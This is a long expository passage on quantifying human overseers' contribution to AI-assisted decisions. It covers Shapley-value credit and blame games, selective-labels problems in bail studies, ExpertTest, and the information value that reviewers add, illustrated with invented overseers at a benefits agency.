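Each overseer did the same work in every row. A low baseline makes the overseers look alike, because almost any competent person does much better than making no decisions at all. A high baseline leaves a smaller gain to divide, so differences in how they used the AI matter more. Ben's share becomes negative because the damage he does to the AI's recommendations outweighs his small advantage over the older program.

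The meaning of "human alone" matters just as much. We assumed that Ann would read the files if she had no AI. If she would instead sign at random, v(human) is 0.50 and her share is 0%. An analyst with only a log might score Ann's recorded decisions as if she had made them without the AI. Those decisions are 85% correct because she copied the AI, so her share would rise to 50%.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a similar error in machine learning, where analysts use Shapley values to explain which inputs led a model to its output. In one example, the model ignores an input whose value reveals the value of an input the model does use. A common version of the method gives the two inputs equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that results differ so much between versions that the Shapley value's uniqueness theorem is meaningless in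 practice.

Removing an overseer from a calculation is a similar problem to removing an input from a model, but harder. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes Shapley values as a family of definitions that differ in how they represent an absent input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that analysts may look for a neutral baseline where none exists. An agency could reasonably use as its baseline what it would do if both the overseer and the AI were unavailable. It should at least choose the baseline before it knows whom the choice will favour.

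Some choices of v make an overseer's conduct irrelevant. Suppose a decision takes effect only if the AI recommends it and an overseer signs it, and let v be 1 if the decision takes effect and 0 otherwise. Neither party can put a decision into effect alone, so v(human), v(AI) and v(nobody) are 0, while v(both) is 1. The human's Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, or ½. Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan all get ½ for every decision, and so does the AI. If a supervisor must sign too, each of the three gets a third. This game measures the power that the rules give to a signature, so the result is not evidence that the overseer supplied half of the judgement.

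### The axioms and what they mean for accountability

Supporters of the Shapley value often defend it by its axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives four:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).
- Symmetry: players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
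- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of her values in the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. To see why, we can break Ann's game into simpler parts. Alone, Ann would add 0.30 and the AI would add 0.35, for a total of 0.65, but together they add only 0.35, so the overlap between their abilities cancels 0.30. Each party keeps what it would add alone, because the other is a null player in that part. The overlap depends on both parties being present, so symmetry and efficiency require us to divide it equally. Linearity lets us add the parts, which gives Ann 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, as before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that we can break any game into such parts.

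H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that symmetry, strong monotonicity and efficiency are also enough to determine the Shapley value. Strong monotonicity means that if a player adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, her value is at least as high in the first.

The axioms determine a unique rule, but they may not suit accountability. Efficiency, which requires full allocation, is clearly useful for dividing money. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that responsibility should be fully allocated too, because otherwise we can't tell whether some of it belongs to nobody or we have just failed to find the people who bear it. But it also holds that nobody's responsibility should exceed what they could have foreseen. These two requirements conflict if an overseer approves a denial because of a forgery that nobody could have detected. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent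 Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) discusses the philosopher David Cooper's 1968 objection that a group's blame may not divide among its members. Cooper compared a group to a stew, whose flavour comes from the way its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has a definite share of it.

The symmetry axiom is fair as long as the value function v includes everything that matters, but v doesn't include anyone's duties. If a decision needs both an official who must by law examine each file and a clerk who only stamps it, the two get equal shares. An agency that wanted to hold the official to a higher standard would have to do so outside the formula.

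The null-player axiom gives no credit to a player who adds nothing to any group. It doesn't apply to Ann, even though she adds nothing when she rubber-stamps the AI's decisions, because she would add 300 correct decisions if she worked without the AI.

Linearity is mainly a convenience that lets the agency calculate values separately for denials and payments, or for each month, and then add them. It is harder to justify when one result affects another, such as when careful reviews in March lead the developer to fix an error in the AI in April. Strong monotonicity looks more attractive for accountability, since an overseer's value then depends only on what she adds. But what she adds to each possible group is different from how well she performs, which has an awkward consequence for blame.

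### A game for dividing blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define a game in which the players divide blame for a shortfall, which is the difference between the best result they could have achieved together and the one they did achieve. The value of a group is how much the result would have improved if its members had acted as well as possible while everyone else acted as before. The baseline, with nobody in the group, is therefore what actually happened.

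Suppose the best overseer would get 910 claims right with the present AI, as Cara does. A better AI would get 900 right by itself, and 940 with the best overseer. These numbers are invented, but they let us divide the blame:

| Overseer | Correct now | Only the overseer improves | Only the AI improves | Both improve | Overseer's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 850 | 910 | 900 | 940 | 50 | 40 |
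| Ben | 780 | 910 | 820 | 940 | 125 | 35 |
| Cara | 910 | 910 | 940 | 940 | 0 | 30 |

Ann's blame is ½ × (910 − 850) + ½ × (940 − 900), or 50 claims. Ben's is much higher because he would also spoil many of a better AI's recommendations. Cara's decisions include 90 errors, but her blame is 0 because nobody could have done better with that AI. The same formula that gave the three overseers 43%, 41% and 44% now separates them clearly, because this game compares each of them with a good overseer instead of with a coin.

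Dan's blame is also 0, since every claim in his month was decided correctly. Ann's would have been 0 too if she had worked that month. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is consequentialist, meaning it judges conduct by its results. They illustrate the problem with a collision between two drivers. One ignored a stop sign but could have done nothing else to avoid the crash. The other obeyed the law but would probably have got through safely by speeding. Judged by results alone, the driver who obeyed the law deserves more blame. An agency that wanted to discipline Ann for not reading files would need a rule about reading them as well as this measure.

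### Better performance and higher blame

Another weakness of the Shapley value as a measure of blame is that an agent's blame can rise when she performs better. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0. They earn 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Any other combination earns 0.9.

At first both agents choose 0. Either could have raised the reward to 2 by choosing 2, so they split the shortfall equally and each gets a blame of 1. Suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead. The reward rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1, but the reward is now 0.9 whatever the second agent chooses. The first agent therefore gets all the blame, which rises from 1 to 1.1 even though the team's result improved. This might happen to an overseer whose partial correction of a file prevented the next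 reviewer from correcting it fully.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of dividing blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition while also ensuring that an agent's blame never rises when she performs better.

They then tested the methods on a simulated overseer. One agent steered a figure across an 8-by-8 grid with penalties on some squares, and a second agent, the overseer, could override its moves for a small penalty. The overseer planned its interventions using a belief about how often the first agent would move well. It performed best when this belief was correct, so a measure that encouraged good oversight would have given it the least blame then. Under both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, however, an overseer could get less blame by misjudging the first agent than by judging it accurately.

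A simple method that does reward better performance is to blame each agent for the improvement she could have made alone. But this works badly when people have to act together. Suppose a panel of three unanimously approves a wrongful denial that two votes could have stopped. No member could have changed the result alone, so each gets no blame. The Banzhaf index instead assigns too much blame. Each member would have been decisive in two of the four possible groups of colleagues, so each gets ½, and the total is 1.5 for one wrongful denial.

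Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each group, we find how much its members could have improved the result and divide this equally among the members who matter, meaning those who would add something to at least one group. We then average over all the non-empty groups. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Blame of each panel member | Total for the panel | First agent's blame, before and after improving |
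|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 1 | 1, then 1.1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1, then 1.1 |
| Improvement possible alone | 0 | 0 | 2, then 1.1 |
| Average participation | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1, then 0.73 |

Average participation never assigns more blame than the shortfall, but it leaves some of the blame unassigned. It also guarantees that an agent's blame does not rise when the agent performs better, provided that the same agents continue to matter. In a second simulation, four agents had to coordinate their moves, and average participation assigned less total blame as success required more of them to cooperate. The Shapley value always assigned the full amount.

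Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, find a similar conflict in the division of credit. Suppose an overseer can either leave 1,000 claims to the AI, which gets 850 right, or decide them herself and get 800 right. A coin toss would get about 500 right, so the AI earns all the credit for 350 extra correct decisions if she leaves the claims to it, and she earns all the credit for 300 if she decides them herself. If she wants credit, she will decide the claims herself, and the agency will get 50 more of them wrong.

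Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that any rule with efficiency, the null-player condition and linearity, or even a weaker form of linearity, can create such incentives, and that the resulting loss can be almost all of the possible benefit. Another rule they give avoids the problem by dividing the result equally among everyone who could have contributed under some option. The overseer would then earn 175 by leaving the claims to the AI and 150 by deciding them herself. However, Ann and Cara would each get half of any given result, because a person's share depends only on whether they could have contributed.

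### Blame when conduct is uncertain

Investigators seldom know exactly how each party behaved. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that this uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

To apply the rule, we take each agent separately, calculate their blame under every pattern of conduct that fits the evidence, and use the lowest result. For example, if Ann has missed all five planted errors, the investigator would have to allow for a hit rate of up to 45% and assign her the lowest blame found in that range.

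In the simulations, using a single best estimate of everyone's conduct typically assigned too much blame to at least one agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The cautious version of the Shapley value never assigned an agent too much blame, but it assigned less blame in total as the evidence got worse. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that this could encourage bad behaviour. An agency that used the cautious version would also give its overseers a reason to prefer poor records, unless it penalised missing records separately.

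### Blame for failing to act together

Friedenberg and Halpern apply the Shapley value to the overfishing fishermen. They first extend Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness formula to a whole group by considering what its members could have achieved by coordinating and how hard it would have been to coordinate. The fishermen as a group bear a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but little if they share no language and can't communicate. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

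Friedenberg and Halpern describe a seven-member committee that rejects a good bill by five votes to two. Each member could have put pressure on the others or, at a further cost, changed her own vote. One member who voted no believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000 units. Given these beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote would cost only 500 units, hers rises to 0.120. A member with the first set of beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have done more to persuade the others.

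A panel member who votes against a wrongful denial could likewise bear a little blame for not arguing harder. That seems right if she had time to speak to her colleagues, but not if the agency's software only let her click a button. The formula can represent this difference through the cost of coordination, but somebody has to estimate that cost.

The results also depend on whose beliefs we use. If the committee member thinks that pressure would be less effective, the group's blameworthiness falls from 0.390 to 0.317, while her own rises from 0.073 to 0.079. When the group has fewer good options, her vote can matter more. Each calculation uses one member's beliefs, so we can't add the members' scores to get a total for the committee. Efficiency holds only if we use the same beliefs for every member, such as what a reasonable member would have believed.

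### Detecting complete trust in the AI

The blame game depends on what an overseer could have done better. A game based instead on how she would have responded to a change can detect an overseer who simply follows the AI. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) tested such a game using a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In each round, an AI recommended one of eight treatments and a simulated clinician either accepted it or chose another. A setting controlled how much the clinician trusted the AI.

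The researchers generated 600 cases in which treatment failed and looked for single actions that, if changed, would probably have saved the patient. Part of the benefit of such a change comes directly from the patient's altered condition, and the rest comes from the different decisions the clinician and the AI then make. To divide this second part, the researchers let some players respond to the change while the others repeated their original actions, and calculated Shapley values from the results.

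As trust increased, the clinician's share fell, and it reached zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely. Ann would get zero in such a game, since she never responds to anything herself. Dan might still get a share even if he had never overridden the AI, because he would respond if a changed case led it to make an error. This distinction depends on a model of how Dan would behave in cases that never occurred. Triantafyllou and colleagues wrote such a model for the simulated clinician, but a hospital would have to estimate one for a real clinician.

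They also show how such a division could affect blame. In one failed case, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10, and overriding it with a drug that raises blood pressure would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment. Some of that improvement would have come from the AI's later responses. If we can't expect the clinician to have predicted those responses, the clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it. The calculation can't determine whether the clinician should have predicted them, because that is a judgement about the job. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that records of who contributed what to a piece of work can be evidence for a decision about accountability but do not settle it.

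### Computing the formula and finding the values

An exact Shapley calculation uses the value of every possible group of players, and n players have 2ⁿ possible groups. One human and one AI require four values, but one human supervising 19 AI agents would require more than a million. *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes that exact calculation is practical only when there are few players and each value takes few resources to obtain.

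For larger games, analysts usually estimate the Shapley value by sampling. They draw a random order, add the players one at a time, record how much each changes the result, and average over many orders. To estimate the Banzhaf index, they sample random groups instead. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) tested the Shapley method on a seven-player game for which the values of all 128 possible groups were known. With 3,000 random orders, the largest error for any player was typically about 0.0009. If two players have equal Shapley values, though, sampling can't rank them reliably however long it runs, because any difference between their estimates is due to chance.

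Allowing for uncertainty about the agents' conduct adds to the computing time. In the simulation with four agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues needed about two seconds to calculate ordinary Shapley values on a laptop and about 92 seconds to calculate the cautious version, which allows for that uncertainty.

For one human and one AI, the arithmetic is easy, but finding the four values is harder. To find v(both) and v(AI), the agency needs the right answers for a sample of claims. To find v(human), it needs an experiment in which the overseer decides claims without the AI. She may work differently when she knows nobody else is checking, or she may have lost some of her skill after years of relying on recommendations. The agency also has to decide what "nobody" means before it can use an experiment to find v(nobody).

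More computing power doesn't correct errors in these values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) derives a limit on the total error that has two parts. One comes from sampling and shrinks as we draw more random orders. The other is twice the largest error in the values themselves, and drawing more orders doesn't reduce it. If each of the agency's four values could be wrong by two percentage points, an overseer's Shapley value could be wrong by four, which is more than the three-point difference between Cara's and Ann's. Testing an overseer on 200 claims would leave a standard error of almost three percentage points in v(human) alone, so an agency could easily rank the two overseers in the wrong order.

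## Comparing decisions with and without the overseer

An agency that needs inputs for a Shapley calculation, or wants to know whether its overseers are worth having, must find out how its decisions would have turned out without them. The log contains the AI's recommendation for every claim, so the agency knows what the AI would have decided alone. It is much harder to know whether those decisions would have been right, because the overseer's decisions affect which outcomes the agency sees.

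### Selective labels

When a judge releases someone before trial, the court later learns whether that person committed a crime or missed a hearing, but if the judge detains them, nobody learns what they would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases receive an outcome, or label. Suppose an algorithm would have released 100 people whom a judge detained. To find out whether the judge improved on the algorithm, we need to know how many of the 100 would have committed a crime if released, which no record can contain.

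The benefits agency could have the same problem if it audits every payment but never rechecks a denied claim. Suppose Cara turns 50 recommended denials into payments and 50 recommended payments into denials, and she is right about 40 in each group. The audit shows that she was right about 40 of the payments, but the agency never learns how many of the denials were right. If an overseer reversed only recommended payments, the agency could not tell whether any of those reversals were right.

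Researchers can go wrong if they assume that detained people would have behaved like released people of the same age, with the same charge and criminal record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, explains why. A judge may release only one of two people with identical records because of something the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo.

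Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a problem of omitted payoffs, which arises when a decision has aims besides the outcome researchers measure. A judge who sentences someone to prison may want to punish a serious crime, even if the person is unlikely to commit another. If researchers measure only reoffending, that sentence looks like a mistake. Bail decisions are easier to study because the law often limits judges to considering what the person will do before trial.

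### Randomly withholding the AI's advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial to get around selective labels. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for signature release or cash bail. The judge received the PSA in a random half of the cases.

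The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful release is a signature release followed by a new crime. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a crime after a signature release. Researchers can observe only the wrongful releases, but they can still use the trial to measure how much the score changes the number of each kind of mistake.

Because the assignment is random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. Some of these people get a signature release, and we can count them. The rest get unnecessary bail. If the first number is higher by 15 in one group, the second must be lower by 15. The following invented figures, for 1,000 people in each group, show the calculation:

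| Judge's decision and the person's behaviour if released | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature release, new crime | 150 | 145 | −5 |
| Signature release, no new crime | 600 | 615 | +15 |
| Cash bail, would have committed a crime | Unknown | Unknown | +5 |
| Cash bail, would have committed no crime | Unknown | Unknown | −15 |

In this example, the score prevents 5 wrongful releases and 15 cases of unnecessary bail, so the judge makes 20 fewer mistakes. We still don't know how many mistakes she makes in total.

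The argument also requires that the score affect people only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told someone their score and that changed the person's behaviour. The scores in some cases must also not influence the judge's decisions in others. To make this second requirement more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests.

In the real trial, the score made no statistically significant difference to wrongful releases, unnecessary bail or the total number of mistakes. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled. Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result.

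The score did change some decisions. According to an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. Because the judge agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it, the score can account for only a small part of the agreement. An auditor with a log of only the cases where the judge saw the recommendation would find agreement in about three quarters of them, and might wrongly conclude that the judge usually followed the score.

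The same method could distinguish Ann from Dan without planted errors. Suppose the agency hid the AI's recommendation for a random half of the claims in Dan's month, when the AI made no errors. Ann would have to decide those claims herself, and her agreement with the AI would fall from 100% to about 80%. If Dan is as accurate without the AI as with it, his agreement would stay at 100%. However, the test would cause Ann to wrongly decide about 100 of the 500 claims without a recommendation, all of which she would have got right by copying the AI.

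### Estimating the results of the algorithm alone

The Dane County trial compared decisions made with and without the AI. Measuring what the overseer adds requires a comparison with decisions made by the AI alone, but no court in the trial let the PSA decide alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate bounds, which are the best and worst results the algorithm could have had, given the trial's data.

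If the judge and the PSA agree, removing the judge changes nothing, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree. The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the score. In 195 of them, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature release, so we can observe whether the person committed a crime after release. In another 89, the PSA recommended a signature release and the judge required cash bail, so we can't observe whether the person would have committed a crime under a signature release.

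Suppose a quarter of the 195 committed a new crime. The PSA alone would have avoided about 49 wrongful releases but imposed unnecessary bail on the other 146 people, a net 97 more mistakes than the judge made. It would have made another 89 mistakes if all of the 89 would have committed a crime after release, and 89 fewer if none would have. In total, the PSA alone would have made between 8 and 186 more mistakes than the judge, a difference of 1 to 20 percentage points.

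Using both groups together gives tighter bounds, because randomisation makes their cases comparable. The judge required cash bail against the score's recommendation in 7.4% of cases after seeing the score, compared with 9.4% when the judge did not see it, so seeing the score left fewer unknown outcomes. In general, the more often the overseer and the AI agree, the more precisely we can compare them.

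With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions, with no significant difference in wrongful releases. Which decision-maker is better overall therefore depends on how serious each mistake is relative to the other. The evidence favours the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. At lower ratios the evidence is inconclusive, and it didn't favour the PSA at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

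They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that newer systems have since far surpassed, and it too would have imposed much more unnecessary bail than the judge. The method is useful in that researchers can test any algorithm on the same cases after the trial is over, including one that did not exist at the time.

The definition of a mistake is limited because it counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime after a signature release, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. Some people pay bail and go free.

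### Comparing judges with the algorithm at equal release rates

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where every bail judge sees a risk score and a recommendation. The study was not a randomised trial, but the court assigned judges to cases by a rota of shifts, so chance largely determined which judge each person got among those arrested at the same time. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

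Angelova and colleagues first separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases 95% of defendants will usually have to release some riskier people than a judge who releases 70%, even if both are equally good at recognising risk. For each judge, they therefore imagine a version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores. They compare the misconduct rate among the people the judge releases with the rate among those this version would release. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who differs from the original algorithm only in leniency will have the same misconduct rate as the imagined version. A judge with a lower rate must be better than the algorithm at picking out the people who are safe to release.

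The algorithm would release some people whom the judges detained, so their misconduct has to be estimated. If a judge released everyone with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be a fair estimate for everyone below that cutoff, because cases reach judges largely by chance. Few judges are this lenient, but many come close. Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. They repeat this for different cutoffs. The line predicts a misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court released everyone.

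Without the random assignment of judges, the data would barely narrow down the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm. Detained people might all have committed misconduct if released, or they might all have behaved well, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues instead estimate that 90% of the judges do worse than the algorithm and 10% do better. On average, the judges' decisions raise misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of the judges do worse than they would by choosing at random whom to release, although this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

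The actual misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% predicted if the court had released everyone. This shows that the judges were not very good at choosing whom to detain. Releasing everyone would still increase the total amount of misconduct, from about 13 cases per 100 people arrested to about 15, because the judges released only 83% of defendants.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded characteristics alone. The skilled judges made better decisions than the model of their group, so their departures from their usual pattern must have reflected something useful. The unskilled judges did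 worse than the model of theirs. The skilled judges resemble Cara in the benefits agency example, and many of the others resemble Ben.

Some of the less skilled judges' errors are easy to recognise. These judges were more reluctant to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone, though neither fact predicts misconduct very well. They also overreacted to news: after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed.

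These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the line through the judges' misconduct rates continues as expected up to a release rate of 100%. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The second assumption is that judges are trying to prevent misconduct, the only aim the law allows them there. A judge might privately care more about violent crime than about missed hearings. When the researchers allowed for this by weighting each kind of misconduct by its social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

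### How both bail studies can be right

The Dane County judge appears to make better decisions than the algorithm, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city make worse ones. These findings are compatible, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the PSA's recommendations unchanged. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases that the judge decided without the score, and the judge required it in 25.2%. An algorithm that much harsher than the judge will tend to impose more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people well by risk. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by making the algorithm exactly as lenient as each judge. In signal detection terms, they come close to comparing sensitivity alone, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison also reflects the threshold that the algorithm's designers chose. Their comparison is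 more relevant to a court that must adopt an algorithm's recommendations unchanged, and Angelova and colleagues' is more relevant to one that can set its own threshold.

Their baselines differ too. The finding that the PSA brought no gain comes from comparing decisions made with the score to decisions made without it. In the mid-Atlantic city, every judge had the score, and the comparison was with the algorithm alone. Both results could hold in the same court if judges paid little attention to a very good algorithm. Showing them the score would then bring no gain, and they would still do worse than the algorithm alone.

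The courts and the algorithms also differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that such comparisons may reflect the particular instrument researchers test. The results also depend on the judges, since one in ten of the mid-Atlantic judges beat the algorithm and a court might have more judges like them. Neither study therefore justifies a general claim that human overseers improve or worsen an AI's decisions.

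### Swapping the decisions of matched cases

An overseer can be less accurate than an AI and still know something that the AI does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for such knowledge, called ExpertTest. It asks whether an expert can tell apart cases that look the same to the algorithm:

1. Pair up cases that have identical recorded inputs, or inputs as similar as possible.
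2. Count the mistakes in the expert's real decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, and then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and find how often the swapped decisions contain as few mistakes as the real ones.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded inputs, it shouldn't matter which of two identical cases received which decision, so swapping the decisions should reduce mistakes as often as it adds them. If swapping nearly always adds mistakes, the expert must have had other information. The share from the last step is the test's p-value, the probability that an expert without such information would do this well by luck.

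Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. They often base this decision partly on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days.

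| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 would have been right more often than the doctors and missed hardly any more patients who needed care. A hospital that judged by accuracy alone might conclude that the doctors added nothing.

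ExpertTest gives a different result. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' two decisions would change the number of mistakes, because the doctors admitted only one of the patients and only one had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 pairs. The p-value was below 0.001, so they must have been using information that the score lacks. For instance, they can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not among the nine inputs. No algorithm with only those inputs could use this information.

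Selective labels were less of a problem here than in the bail studies, because the hospitals could see whether patients sent home came back. A different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, so the first doctor's decision did not directly determine the outcome. But the test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome at all. If admission prevented some patients from getting worse, correct decisions to admit them would look unnecessary.

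An auditor can also use the test with the AI's recommendation as the only input. At the benefits agency, the auditor would randomly pair claims that have the same recommendation, which gives 500 pairs. Swapping Cara's decisions within each pair would add mistakes in about 67 pairs and remove them in about one. Swapping Ben's would add mistakes in about 11 pairs and remove them in about 11. Swapping would change nothing for Ann or Dan, because each made the same decision on every claim with the same recommendation.

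If the auditor instead treated everything in the file as input, it would be very hard to find two identical claims. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend the idea to such cases by sorting them into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than chance. If a human's judgements still predict the outcome within a group, they add something those algorithms can't supply. In their test on chest X-rays, humans did no better than the algorithms on average, but human judgement could improve the predictions for a group that made up nearly 30% of patients. A hospital could use such results to decide which scans a person should read.

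### Measuring the information an overseer adds

ExpertTest detects whether an overseer has extra information, but with enough cases, even a very small amount will produce a low p-value. We can use entropy again to measure the amount. The following calculation is our own, does not appear in any of these papers, and uses the invented figures for the four overseers.

Before we look at Cara's decision on a claim, there is a 15% chance that the AI's recommendation is wrong. This leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the right answer. If Cara overrides the recommendation, the chance that it is wrong rises to 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits. If she approves it, the chance falls to 7.8%, which leaves 0.39 bits. She overrides one claim in ten, so the average uncertainty that remains is:

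0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.39 = 0.43 bits

For each claim, Cara's decisions therefore supply 0.61 − 0.43 = 0.18 bits of information about the right answer beyond what the AI's recommendation provides. A recommendation still has a 15% chance of being wrong whether Ben approves or overrides it, so his decisions supply 0 bits. The Responsibility Quantification score was 0.469 for both overseers. This measure distinguishes them, but calculating it requires knowing the right answers.

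An overseer's decisions can contain information even if they make the results worse. Suppose an overseer overrides 100 recommendations, divided evenly between denials and payments, and is right about 40. She would make 830 correct decisions, 20 fewer than the AI alone. But 40% of the recommendations she overrides are wrong, compared with 12% of those she approves, so her decisions supply about 0.03 bits of information per claim. The agency shouldn't let her overrides take effect automatically, but it would be sensible to send those claims to a second reviewer. The emergency doctors may be in a similar position.

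Bits don't show whether the information is worth having. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure its value by how much it could improve decisions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the AI and the human are right and makes the best possible use of what they say. The value that the human adds is:

Value = R(AI and human) − R(AI alone)

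Here R is the average payoff that the ideal decision-maker would achieve with the information in brackets. If each correct decision at the benefits agency is worth one point, R(AI alone) is 0.85. Given Cara's decisions as well, the ideal decision-maker would accept all her overrides and get 0.91, so her information adds 0.06 points per claim, or 60 more correct decisions in the month. Ben's information adds nothing, because the ideal decision-maker would ignore his decisions.

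| Overseer | Information beyond the AI's recommendation | Value of that information | Actual change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 bits | 0 claims | 0 |
| Ben | 0 bits | 0 claims | −70 on average |
| Cara | 0.18 bits | 60 claims | +60 |
| Dan | 0 bits | 0 claims | 0 |

Ben's row shows the main limitation of this measure, which is that it can't fall below zero however much damage the overseer does in practice. This is because it measures what someone could do with the overseer's judgement. Dan gets zero because the AI left him nothing to correct.

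The value of the overseer's information also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad, the overseer who is right in 40 of her 100 overrides falls short of the break-even point of one in two, and her information is worth nothing. If a wrongful denial were twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the break-even point for reversing a denial would fall to one in three, and her information would have some value.

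Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) later called this quantity agent-complementary information value in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. They also defined a version for individual cases, which measures how much a particular piece of information, such as one AI prediction, could improve decisions in the cases where it occurs. An agency could use it to find the claims for which an overseer most needs to see the AI's output.

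Guo and colleagues applied their measures to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes (fakes made with AI). The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could have obtained from all the available information, and people's own judgements provided about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before giving a final answer, their answers provided only about 30%. They had lost much of the useful information in the predictions, so anyone relying only on their final answers would have done better with the AI's predictions. In contrast, when the researchers studied chest X-rays, radiologists' reports added value to the predictions of all five AI models tested, and each model added value to the reports.

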